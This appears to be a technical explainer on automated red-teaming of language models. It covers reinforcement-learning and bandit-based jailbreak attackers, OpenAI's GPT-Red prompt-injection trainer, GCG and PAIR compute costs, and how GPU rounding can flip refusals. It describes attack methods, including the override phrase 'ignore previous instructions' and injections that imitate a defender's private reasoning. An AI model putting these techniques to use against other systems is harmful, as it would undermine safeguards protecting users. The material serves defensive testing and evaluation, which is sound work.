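An attacker can also learn by changing its own weights. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a prompt *y*, the target gives a response *z*, and a judge assigns a score *T*(*y*, *z*) between 0 and 1. Because the target's responses vary, the reward for a prompt is its average score:

*R*(*y*) = E[*T*(*y*, *z*)].

Training then makes high-reward prompts more likely. But an attacker can maximise its average reward by repeating one excellent attack, a failure called mode collapse. The repetitive attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 had partly collapsed in this way.

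*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose only two attacks exist, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. An attacker that maximises reward would always use the first. One that follows the proportional rule would use the first about 53% of the time and the second about 47%, so the tester would learn about both weaknesses.

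*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists other remedies from earlier research. Developers can add a reward for novelty or for differing from past attacks, or use quality-diversity search, which looks for strong attacks of many kinds instead of a single best one.

Another approach is to keep updating the defender during training so that old attacks stop working. This may only delay the loss of attack diversity. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found such a delay, but the attackers had still converged by iteration 24.

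Training can also narrow an attacker if the reward comes from a general content-safety classifier. The attacker may learn to elicit whichever kind of harmful output is easiest to get, such as profanity, and never learn to elicit other kinds. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tried to build an attacker that accepts any goal described in plain language. For each goal, a large model generated specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a rubric for judging success. The team used these to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 36,000 instructions.

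The reward had three levels. It was lowest when the software couldn't extract an attack from the output, slightly higher when a properly formatted attack failed, and highest when an attack succeeded. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the attacker write several attacks for the same instruction and favours those that score above the group's average. The attacker therefore learns little from a group in which every attack fails, so training against a very resistant target is hard.

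The trained model attacked more effectively than the original, including on goals absent from its training. The team measured success on those goals with garak's detectors, which weren't used in the reward, so the gains can't come only from learning to score well with the training judge. An extra reward for diversity slightly reduced success on the training goals but improved it on new ones. It also sometimes caused training to collapse.

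*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) describes a method that keeps the attacker model's weights fixed and trains a much smaller model to choose the attacker's instructions. Each instruction combines a harmful request with one or more known jailbreak tactics. The researchers had about 50,500 requests and 13,300 tactics, which give more than 8 trillion combinations of one request with two tactics.

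The software treats the choice of combination as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, in which a player divides a limited number of pulls between machines that have paid well and machines that have rarely been tried. In each trial, it samples 500 combinations, and a small neural network estimates the success *μ* and the uncertainty *σ* for each. The software then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and picks the one with the highest score. A promising combination tends to score well, but an unfamiliar one is sometimes picked because its score varies more. The attacker writes a prompt from the chosen instruction, the target answers, and the software uses the verdict to update the network. It never reuses a successful combination.

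The team ran 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B with one tactic per instruction. One bandit algorithm was weighted towards trying new combinations of requests and tactics, and another towards reusing combinations that had worked. The baseline chose combinations at random.

| Selection method | Successful attempts | Different harmful requests among them | Average similarity between successful attacks |
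|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Bandit that favours exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Bandit that favours exploiting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The exploiting bandit had five times as many successes as random selection, but those successes covered only 22% more requests. The exploring bandit had about a third as many successes and covered the most requests. A team looking for the range of a target's weaknesses would learn more from the exploring bandit, despite its much lower attack success rate. However, the method can't discover a completely new tactic because it only selects from its collection.

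### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, combines most of these ideas on a far larger scale. OpenAI built it by training GPT-5.5 to carry out attacks, mainly through prompt injection. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models, and the company calls it the largest documented safety training run.

Each scenario starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. GPT-Red can change one piece of content that the defending model will read, for instance a search result or the body of an email, but it can't change the user's instructions or other privileged files. Its input usually includes the user's latest message and the original content that it will replace.

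The attacker, GPT-Red, writes a draft attack to a file and submits it to a tool called defender_model, which inserts the attack into the scenario and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, feedback from judges and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. GPT-Red can then revise the file and try again, or write code that generates many variations. In one exercise, it found a secret number by repeatedly dividing up the possibilities and testing which part contained it. Most outside attackers would have less information, since they wouldn't see the judges' feedback and often wouldn't see token probabilities.

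GPT-Red and its defenders trained together, a method called self-play. One round goes as follows:

1. The software selects a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a harmful goal.
2. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The software discards the results of the drafts.
3. Automated checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
4. The software inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender continues from that point.
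5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity checks stop the attacker from winning in ways that a real attacker couldn't. They can reject text that is too long or doesn't fit the format of the tool's output. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a change of form, such as a translation, because the response would give the user nothing new. The defender's reward is set up so that the defender can't score well by abandoning every task that looks suspicious.

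OpenAI first trained the attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play with a single defender, but it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI then used many defenders with different strengths, so that GPT-Red had to probe each one for its weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed, OpenAI tried the attacks found against each model on the other eight. The attacks often didn't work on the other models, which suggests that GPT-Red had learnt to adapt.

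The attacker's tactics also changed during training. Early attacks bluntly ordered the defender to ignore previous instructions. Later ones included text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender would treat the attacker's plan as its own.

#### The comparison with human attackers

OpenAI measured GPT-Red's lead over human testers, 84% against 13%, on a replica of a public indirect-injection challenge held in 2025. It removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones for the same scenarios. It also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. With a single attempt and no access to the defender, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers. With the defender_model tool it did considerably better, and GPT-Red did better still. So some of GPT-Red's advantage over people comes from being able to test drafts and some from training.

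Training mattered most on hard problems. In ten tests that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier ones, but only GPT-Red continued to find successful attacks on the harder ones.

OpenAI cautions that these results don't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so a test that relies on it would be weaker in those areas.

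#### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked the new model in the challenge scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 challenge. The judge had marked one of them as successful, but a person checked it and found that this was a mistake.

The hardest tests used material that OpenAI had kept out of training. The company trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held back the stronger half, along with some datasets and the entire area of agentic coding. On these tests, the defender's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. By contrast, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

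Failure rates for this generation of models therefore run from 0.05% to nearly 50%, depending on the test, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks it covers. OpenAI points out that ambiguous tasks and errors in labels or rewards sometimes make a perfect score impossible, so part of the shortfall on the hard sets may not reflect real failures. The challenge replica also left out the protections around the model, so attacks would succeed more often against it than against the finished product.

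Another reason for caution about the figure of under 4% is that the attacker in that test had supplied training material for the target. Yun and colleagues found that a model trained against one attack method could remain fairly vulnerable to another. The human-written attacks provide a more independent check, but people wrote them for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. A stronger test would use a capable attacker that played no part in the training and could query the new model freely.

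OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that work across many harmful requests. OpenAI says the search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU.

### What a successful attack can reveal

The right fix for the 12 flagged responses in the example depends on how the attacker found them. If they came from fixed templates, the assistant has a known weakness that anyone could exploit by copying a prompt from the internet. The team could add the templates to its filter or training data, though the assistant might still comply with a reworded prompt.

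If the 12 prompts came from Best-of-N, their exact wording matters much less. The assistant probably has some chance of complying with those requests under many wordings, and the attacker kept trying until one worked. Blocking these 12 would achieve almost nothing. The team would need to make compliance less likely across the whole range of wordings, or catch the harmful answers with an output filter.

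PAIR, GCG and trained attackers adjust to the target's replies or weights, so they can find weaknesses specific to it, but they also find weaknesses it shares with other models. Zymet and colleagues trained their exploiting bandit against Mistral-7B and then used it, unchanged, against Llama-3-70B. It succeeded in 25% of attempts, compared with 9% for random selection and 45% for a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B. Much of what it had learnt evidently applied to both models, and some of the gap between 25% and 45% presumably came from weaknesses specific to one of them.

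Attacks from AutoRISE and AgenticRed are harder to classify. An evolved program may contain a new technique or just a good arrangement of old ones, so someone has to read the code to tell which. AutoRISE's replay rates show that even these prompts can succeed partly by luck.

The team can investigate its results by sending each of the 12 flagged prompts 20 more times to the assistant and 20 times to an unrelated model. That takes only 480 requests, about a quarter as many as the original test. A prompt that works 18 times on the assistant and never on the other model points to a weakness specific to the assistant. If it works often on both, the weakness is probably more general. If it works only once or twice on the assistant, the original success was due in large part to chance, and the team should expect other wordings of that request to succeed occasionally too.

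## How the work is run on GPU workers

Attack methods differ in how many model calls they make and in which calls have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Both affect how many attempts a team can make with the GPUs and time it has, and therefore how many successful attacks it finds.

### A job from queue to log

Large tests usually run on software that separates the parts of the loop. OpenRT, the framework from Wang and colleagues, has six components: the model, the dataset, the attack, the judge, an evaluator that calculates the results and an orchestrator that runs the others. A team can replace one component, or move the judge to another GPU, without rewriting the rest.

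In the example, the queue could start with 2,000 jobs, one for each attempt. Each job lists the goal, the attempt number, the attack method, the random seed, the model versions and the settings.

1. A worker takes a job, and the queue marks it as in progress so that no other worker takes it.
2. The attacker produces a prompt.
3. The target generates a response, and the worker saves the prompt and the response.
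4. The judge returns a verdict, and the worker saves that too.
5. The worker marks the job as finished and takes another.

Saving the response before judging it means that only the verdict is lost if the judge crashes. The team can also try a different judge later without running the target again.

Workers crash, requests time out and GPUs run out of memory, so the queue usually reissues a job if the worker hasn't returned a result within a set time. But the first worker may only have been slow, in which case the log will contain two responses for one attempt. If the software counts a success in either response, the attack gets an extra try at that goal. Keeping only the response that arrived first prevents this, as long as that rule is set before anyone sees the verdicts.

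Errors can also go unnoticed in the results. The software that Ehghaghi and colleagues used for *Risk Under Pressure* records a verdict of "safe" if the judge's output is unreadable or the call to the judge fails. This keeps a long run going, but a broken judge would make the target look robust. A separate "error" verdict would reveal the fault.

Long jobs also need checkpoints, saved states from which they can restart. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker on a cluster that allotted time in four-hour slots. One pass through the training data took about 15 hours, including at least one hour spent restarting.

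### Which steps can run at the same time

Attempts can run in parallel if none of them needs the result of another.

| Method | What can run at the same time | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Every attempt at every goal | Nothing |
| Best-of-N | Every attempt at every goal | Only the decision to stop |
| PAIR | Different goals, or separate conversations about one goal | Each rewrite, for the last reply and verdict |
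| GCG | The candidate suffixes in one iteration | The next iteration, for the best candidate |
| Bandit selection | The scoring of possible instructions | The next choice, for the last verdict |
| Reinforcement learning | The attacks in one training batch | The next batch, for the updated weights |

Suppose an attempt takes ten seconds from prompt to verdict, and the GPUs can run 200 attempts at once without slowing down. Running 2,000 attempts one after another would take more than five and a half hours, but running them in ten rounds of 200 would take 100 seconds. PAIR could be this fast too if it worked on 200 goals at once, with one rewrite per goal in each round. But a single PAIR conversation with 2,000 rewrites would take over five and a half hours, no matter how many GPUs the team added.

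Running attempts in parallel also reduces the savings from early stopping. If a team starts 50 attempts at one goal together and the first succeeds, it has already spent GPU time on the other 49.

The bandit system from Zymet and colleagues updates after each verdict, before it chooses the next instruction. Its 10,000 trials took 10 to 12 hours, or about four seconds each. The random baseline took about as long, although its trials don't depend on earlier verdicts and could in principle all have run at once.

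Reinforcement learning runs partly in parallel and partly in sequence. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker wrote five attacks for each of 128 instructions before every update, so 640 attacks could run at once. One pass through the 36,220 training instructions required about 283 updates, one after another.

### Fitting the models into memory

A GPU runs a model quickly only if the model's weights are in the GPU's own memory. The example's target takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a judge of the same size another 16. Both fit together on an L40S, the 48-gigabyte NVIDIA GPU that Ehghaghi and colleagues used. They also stored the judge's weights at four bits each, which reduces an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4 gigabytes.

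A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, so a team has to split it across several GPUs. Zymet and colleagues used four GPUs for Llama-3-70B, four more for the attacker, and one each for the judge and the bandit.

If the models don't fit in GPU memory together, a team can run the test in stages. The workers generate and save every response, then remove the target from memory, load the judge and run it on the saved responses. This works for templates but not for PAIR or early stopping, which need the judge's verdict on each attempt before the next one.

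The GPU also needs memory for the text it is processing. For each token, a language model calculates numbers called keys and values, which it uses again for every later token. The software stores them in a key-value cache so the GPU doesn't have to recalculate them. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token, or 0.26 gigabytes for a 2,000-token exchange. A 48-gigabyte GPU with a 16-gigabyte target and a 4-gigabyte judge would have room for about 100 such exchanges, or somewhat fewer because the calculations also need memory.

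### Why batching raises throughput

The GPU has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory to generate each token. An L40S reads about 860 gigabytes per second, so one pass over 16 gigabytes of weights takes about 19 milliseconds. A 250-token response therefore takes at least 4.6 seconds, and the GPU's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

Batching uses each pass over the weights for several responses. With 32 requests in a batch, the GPU produces 32 tokens in roughly the time it would need for one. The example's 2,000 responses contain about 500,000 tokens, which would take 2.6 hours to generate one response at a time and about five minutes in batches of 32. That is the ideal case. As batches grow, the arithmetic or the cache becomes the limit, and in a simple batch the short responses wait for the longest one. Serving programs such as vLLM reduce the waiting by starting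 a new request whenever a response finishes. (Batching can also slightly change the responses.)

A language model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text, because it can process all the existing tokens in one pass. A judge that processes 2,000 tokens and outputs one word does a lot of arithmetic in a short time.

### Computing a shared beginning once

Many requests in a test begin with the same text, because every prompt to the assistant starts with its system prompt and every call to the judge starts with the same instructions. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software can calculate them once for the shared beginning and reuse them. vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, can do this for ordinary requests.

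Serving programs don't help much with gradient attacks such as GCG because they run outside the software that calculates gradients. In each iteration of GCG, the candidates contain the same harmful request and differ only in the suffix. An ordinary cache avoids recalculating the shared part, but it holds a copy of that part for every candidate, so memory limits the number of candidates in a batch.

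*Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache that keeps only one copy. It expands that copy for one model layer at a time and discards the expanded version before moving to the next layer.

The average HarmBench request has 78 tokens, the suffix usually has 20, and the text that the search tries to elicit averages 93. Processing all of this for 128 candidates takes about 24,500 tokens per iteration. If the GPU processes the request only once, the total falls to about 14,600, or 40% less. In tests with six attacks on five models, the new cache also reduced running time by about 40% compared with no cache, and it halved peak memory compared with an ordinary cache. The attacks remained as effective, and a team could run about two-thirds more iterations in the same time.

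### Counting the computation

Running times depend on the hardware and the software, which makes them hard to compare between studies. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations, the individual multiplications and additions that a model performs. Running a model once over a text, called a forward pass, costs about

*C* ≈ 2*NL*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* the number of tokens. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Costs are usually given in TFLOP, or trillions of operations.

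A template attempt needs a response from the target (*T*) and a verdict from the judge (*J*):

*C*(template) = 2*N*<sub>T</sub>*L*<sub>response</sub> + 2*N*<sub>J</sub>*L*<sub>judge</sub>.

PAIR adds a call to the attacker model (*A*):

*C*(PAIR) = *C*(template) + 2*N*<sub>A</sub>*L*<sub>attacker</sub>.

GCG runs the target on 128 candidates and calculates one gradient. The study counts the gradient as three forward passes: two for the usual cost of a gradient, plus half as much again for operations specific to GCG. The cost of a step is therefore

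*C*(GCG) = (128 + 3) × 2*N*<sub>T</sub>*L*<sub>search</sub> + *C*(template),

where *L*<sub>search</sub> is the length of the request and suffix together.

In the example, the target and the judge each have 8 billion parameters. Suppose the target writes 250 tokens, the judge reads 2,000, and a gradient search would work on 100 tokens.

| Part of the work | Calculation | TFLOP |
|---|---|---:|
| The target writes a response | 2 × 8 billion × 250 | 4 |
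| The judge reads it, with instructions | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
| **One template attempt** | 4 + 32 | **36** |
| The gradient search tries its candidates | 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 | 210 |
| **One gradient step** | 210 + 36 | **246** |

The judge accounts for almost 90% of the compute in a template attempt. The formula slightly understates the target's share because it omits processing the prompt, which would add another 4 TFLOP for a 250-token prompt. For PAIR, a 7-billion-parameter attacker that processes 700 tokens would bring the total to about 46 TFLOP.

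At a sustained 100 TFLOP per second, 2,000 template attempts would take 12 minutes and 2,000 gradient steps would take 82 minutes.

### Why real runs take longer

Ehghaghi and colleagues' runs were much slower than that. On one L40S, a run of 200 goals with up to ten steps each took 0.5 to 1 hour with templates or PAIR and 3 to 10 hours with GCG. The runs stopped early on goals where the attack succeeded, and some of the targets were much smaller than 8 billion parameters. Many runs must therefore have needed far less computation than the example, but they still took two to seven times as long.

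The paper acknowledges that operation counts leave out memory bandwidth, latency and how well the work runs in parallel. Bandwidth alone could explain much of the gap. When a GPU generates the target's responses one at a time, it performs 4 TFLOP in 4.6 seconds, which is less than 1% of the assumed rate. The judge performs eight times as many operations but could finish reading its input in about a third of a second. So the target accounts for 11% of the operations in a template attempt but, without batching, over 90% of the time.

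GCG's candidates are easy to batch, but each step also ends by generating a full response for the judge. Generating 2,000 of these responses one at a time would add 2.6 hours to the 82-minute estimate, bringing it within the measured range.

Operation counts are useful for comparing attacks run on different hardware, but a team planning a test would do better to time 50 attempts on its own GPUs.

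### What an attack costs and what it achieves

*Risk Under Pressure* uses these counts because ordinary success rates do not show how much effort an attack took. If one model complies with a request on the first attempt and another on the tenth, an attack limited to ten attempts succeeds against both, although the second took ten times the effort. In other areas of security, people call this effort a work factor, meaning the amount of computation needed to break a system.

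The study ran its three attacks on ten open models. It used HarmBench and JailbreakBench, a similar collection with 100 goals. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged every response, and the study ran each combination of model and attack with ten random seeds.

For each limit from one to ten steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculated the average computation spent per goal and the share of goals on which the attack had succeeded. Plotting the share against the computation gives a risk-compute curve, which rises early if a model takes little computation to attack. They summarised each curve by the computation at which the attack first succeeded on half the goals. This table gives that figure in TFLOP for seven of the models on HarmBench. "Never" means the attack did not succeed on half the goals within ten steps.

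| Target | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 23 | 39 | 400 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21 | 31 | never |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 25 | 45 | 189 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after supervised fine-tuning | 52 | never | never |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 41 | 80 | 521 |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 26 | 72 | 504 |

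(The study has a second summary, average efficiency, which is supposed to be risk per unit of computation. The printed formula gives an average risk instead, so the published values must come from a different calculation.)

#### Larger models

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model with GCG took 20 times the resources needed to break the smallest, but only 2.8 times with templates. The study concludes that size protects well against resource-intensive attacks but poorly against those that need few resources.

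Part of this difference arises because the study measures computation, and a larger target takes more computation to run even if it is no harder to jailbreak. According to the formulas, one GCG step takes about five times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the small one. A template attempt takes only about 10% more, because most of its computation goes to running the judge. Without these factors, GCG needed roughly four times as many steps on the larger model, and templates needed about two and a half times as many attempts. Size still helped more against GCG than against templates, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 20 and 2.8.

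#### Rankings that change

Tulu 3 is useful for studying training because its developers released a version from each stage. The model resisted attacks best after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. The next two stages raised the success rate of attack templates from 50% to 67% and then 90%. Testing only the final version would have missed this increase.

Other rankings depend on the attacker's compute budget. Under PAIR, the ordinary Qwen3 model resisted better than the safety-trained version at small budgets but worse at larger ones. A success rate measured at a single budget would show only one of these rankings. Success rates can also differ between models that take about the same amount of computation to attack. Templates succeeded on 94% of goals against Qwen2.5-7B and 86% against Qwen3-4B, but reached the halfway point after similar amounts of computation,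 23 and 21 TFLOP respectively.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. On JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded equally often against the last two versions of Tulu 3, and the study describes an 11-TFLOP difference in compute as notable. But the confidence intervals extend about 20 TFLOP or more on either side, and the order is reversed on HarmBench, so it makes more sense to treat the two versions as tied.

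The amount of computation needed also varied by type of harm. For the safety-trained Qwen3 model, templates needed about five times as much computation to reach the halfway point on harassment as on cybercrime. An average across categories would hide how little computation an attacker would need to get help with intrusion.

The PAIR figures may understate the effort that attacks required. In one of the study's examples, the attacker began with a request about illegal downloads and ended, after ten steps, with a question about sharing open-source software. The target answered, and the judge, which had received the rewritten prompt but not the original goal, recorded a success.

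#### Suffixes from a surrogate

In the study's transfer test, Qwen3-8B represented a closed model, and the attacker optimised the GCG suffixes on a separate open model, called a surrogate.

The transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench goals and 6% of JailbreakBench goals. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more computation on the surrogate added little. But an attacker may need only one working prompt, and the target model's owner can't observe the search.

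The compute needed for the transfer depends on which surrogate the study used, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The surrogate is an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model in the methods section but Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results. By the formulas, a step takes about 246 TFLOP with the first and 45 TFLOP with the second.

#### Whether the tables count the judge

The formulas include the judge's compute. The published figures must include it too, because templates reached the halfway point on Qwen2.5-0.5B at 8.2 TFLOP, and even ten responses from that target, at about 0.25 TFLOP each, would account for less than a third of the total.

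With 8.2 TFLOP, the judge could read only about 500 tokens once. Reading 2,000 would take 32 TFLOP. The paper gives an average of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, but its software cuts the prompt to 1,000 characters and the response to 1,500, which together make roughly 600 tokens, plus instructions. The shorter length is therefore more plausible.

The GCG figures have a similar problem. The original Tulu 3 base model reached the halfway point at 59 TFLOP, which is enough for one step only if the request and suffix together have about 24 tokens. The suffix alone has 20 tokens, and the paper gives a combined length of 80 to 120. In both cases, the tables imply about a quarter of the stated length. English text has roughly four characters per token, so a mix-up between characters and tokens could explain both discrepancies, though this is a guess.

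With 500 tokens for the judge and 100 for the search, a template attempt in the example would take 12 TFLOP and a gradient step 222 TFLOP. GCG would then take 18 times as much compute as a template attempt, instead of 7 times. The finding that GCG takes the most compute of the attacks is reliable, but the exact ratios depend on the token counts.

### What real tests have cost

Published budgets range from a few GPU-hours to several hundred.

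| Work | Hardware | Reported or implied cost |
|---|---|---|
| One GCG run in *Risk Under Pressure* | 1 GPU | 3 to 10 GPU-hours |
| Bandit, 10,000 trials against Mistral-7B | 7 GPUs for 10 to 12 hours | 70 to 84 GPU-hours |
| Bandit, 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B | 10 GPUs for 10 to 12 hours | 100 to 120 GPU-hours |
| NVIDIA's attacker, one pass of training | 16 GPUs for about 15 hours | About 240 GPU-hours |
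| AgenticRed, ten generations | 3 GPUs for five days | 360 GPU-hours, or $500 to $1,000 |
| AutoRISE, two searches | None | $116 in fees |

Yuan and colleagues ran AgenticRed's attacker on an H100, its target on an L40 and its judge on an A40, for 120 hours each. That is exactly five days, so the figure counts all the time the GPUs were reserved, including any idle time. They call the cost an upper bound because other people could use the same GPUs during the run. GPT-5, which designed the attack systems, cost only about $10.

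Readers also need the results to interpret GPU-hours. In Zymet and colleagues' tests against Llama-3-70B, the random baseline and the exploiting bandit used similar amounts of GPU time, but the bandit had five times as many successes. The baseline took roughly seven GPU-minutes per success, compared with one and a half for the bandit.

#### Testing through a paid interface

A tester who uses a paid API needs no GPU. The provider stores the model, batches the requests and charges by the token. Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE entirely this way, and its two searches took about 15.4 hours. Against four moderately resistant models, AutoRISE found 579 successful attacks for $41, or 7 cents each. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, it found 258 for $75, or 29 cents each.

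Judging took up 54% to 72% of the spending because three models read every prompt and response. Judging can therefore be the largest expense whether a team pays for tokens or for GPU time. Using a smaller judge or fewer judges saves money but may make the verdicts less reliable.

A tester who uses a paid interface gives up some control. The interface doesn't provide the gradients that GCG needs, and the provider limits the number of requests per minute, so OpenRT's connection to such services retries failed requests automatically. The provider also charges for every token, however slowly the requests arrive. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so efficient batching saves money.

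### How throughput affects the result

Teams often set a limit on time or money and make as many attempts as they can within it. AutoRISE gave each version of its attack program five minutes. If an interface slowed down, a version would make fewer attempts in that time. The scoring gave credit for a harm category only after three successes, so a good program could score lower than a worse one that ran when the interface was faster.

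AgenticRed's budget limited the search to ten generations. Each generation produced three new systems, and the software chose between them by their success rates on 16 goals. A single goal changes that rate by about six percentage points, so luck could easily have decided some of those choices. Padmakumar and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per setting, so their results don't show how much a second run would have differed.

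The same thing can happen to the team in the example. Suppose it has one L40S for one hour, and the assistant has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt at any of the 200 goals. Without batching, an attempt takes about 4.9 seconds, most of it spent writing the response. The team could make about 730 attempts, between three and four per goal, and should expect at least one success on about 7 goals.

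With batches of 32, an attempt takes just under half a second on average, and judging now takes up most of that time. The team could make about 7,700 attempts, or 38 per goal, and should expect at least one success on about 63 goals. The assistant, the attack and the judge are the same in both runs, so a team that wants to compare this month's test with last month's should fix the number of attempts per goal and let the running time vary.

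## How hardware and serving settings change a model's answers

Two runs with the same number of attempts are comparable only if the target stays the same, and some changes are easy to miss, such as a switch to a compressed copy of the model. Answers also vary by design at temperatures above zero, because of sampling. They can vary even at temperature zero when nobody has changed anything, because the GPU's arithmetic depends slightly on how many requests it is processing.

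### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Models store their numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, each result rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

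- If it starts with the large number, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- If it starts with the small numbers, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The same thing happens in BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can only store numbers in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, but adding 1 to either of them first gives a total of exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

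A GPU divides long sums among its cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects the common explanation that answers vary because the cores finish at unpredictable times and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Language models rarely use operations that add results in order of arrival, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives identical results.

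The order of addition changes with the size of the batch. In a large batch, the kernel (the GPU program for one operation) can give each core a whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts. On a shared server, the batch size depends on what other users are doing, so the variation looks random to each user. Serving software can also affect the arithmetic by splitting a long prompt into chunks or reusing cached text (*Vosti*, 2026).

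These differences are tiny, and most have no effect on the text. At temperature zero, a token changes only if rounding alters which candidate is the most likely. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities on four kinds of accelerator. The probabilities varied noticeably in the middle of the range, from about 20% to 80%, and hardly at all near 0% or 100%. The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains why. With two candidate tokens whose scores are *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, the probability of the first is

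*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

If the scores are equal, raising *z*<sub>1</sub> by 0.1 increases *p* from 50% to 52.5%. If *p* is 99%, the same change increases it to 99.1%.

Two candidates for the next word can be almost equally likely, and their order can change between runs. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once a different word is chosen, the rest of the answer can change too, because the model continues from different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. Then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". In total, the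 model produced 80 different answers.

The first few tokens of an answer largely determine whether the model refuses. Rounding won't change a refusal that is almost certain, but when refusing and complying are nearly tied, the rounding differences caused by a change in batch size can change the outcome.

### Twelve configurations

Yuan, Li and colleagues tested how much these differences affect benchmark results. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

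The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME 2024 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
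| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9-point figure amounts to only about three problems, because AIME has 30. On MATH500, over 90% of the first model's answers differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet its accuracy in BF16 varied by only about one point, so most of the changes in wording didn't affect whether the answer was right. Reasoning models are probably more affected because they write more tokens, and each token is another chance for a near-tie. The length of the first model's AIME answers had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

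Using FP32 throughout roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan, Li and colleagues built a compromise, LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

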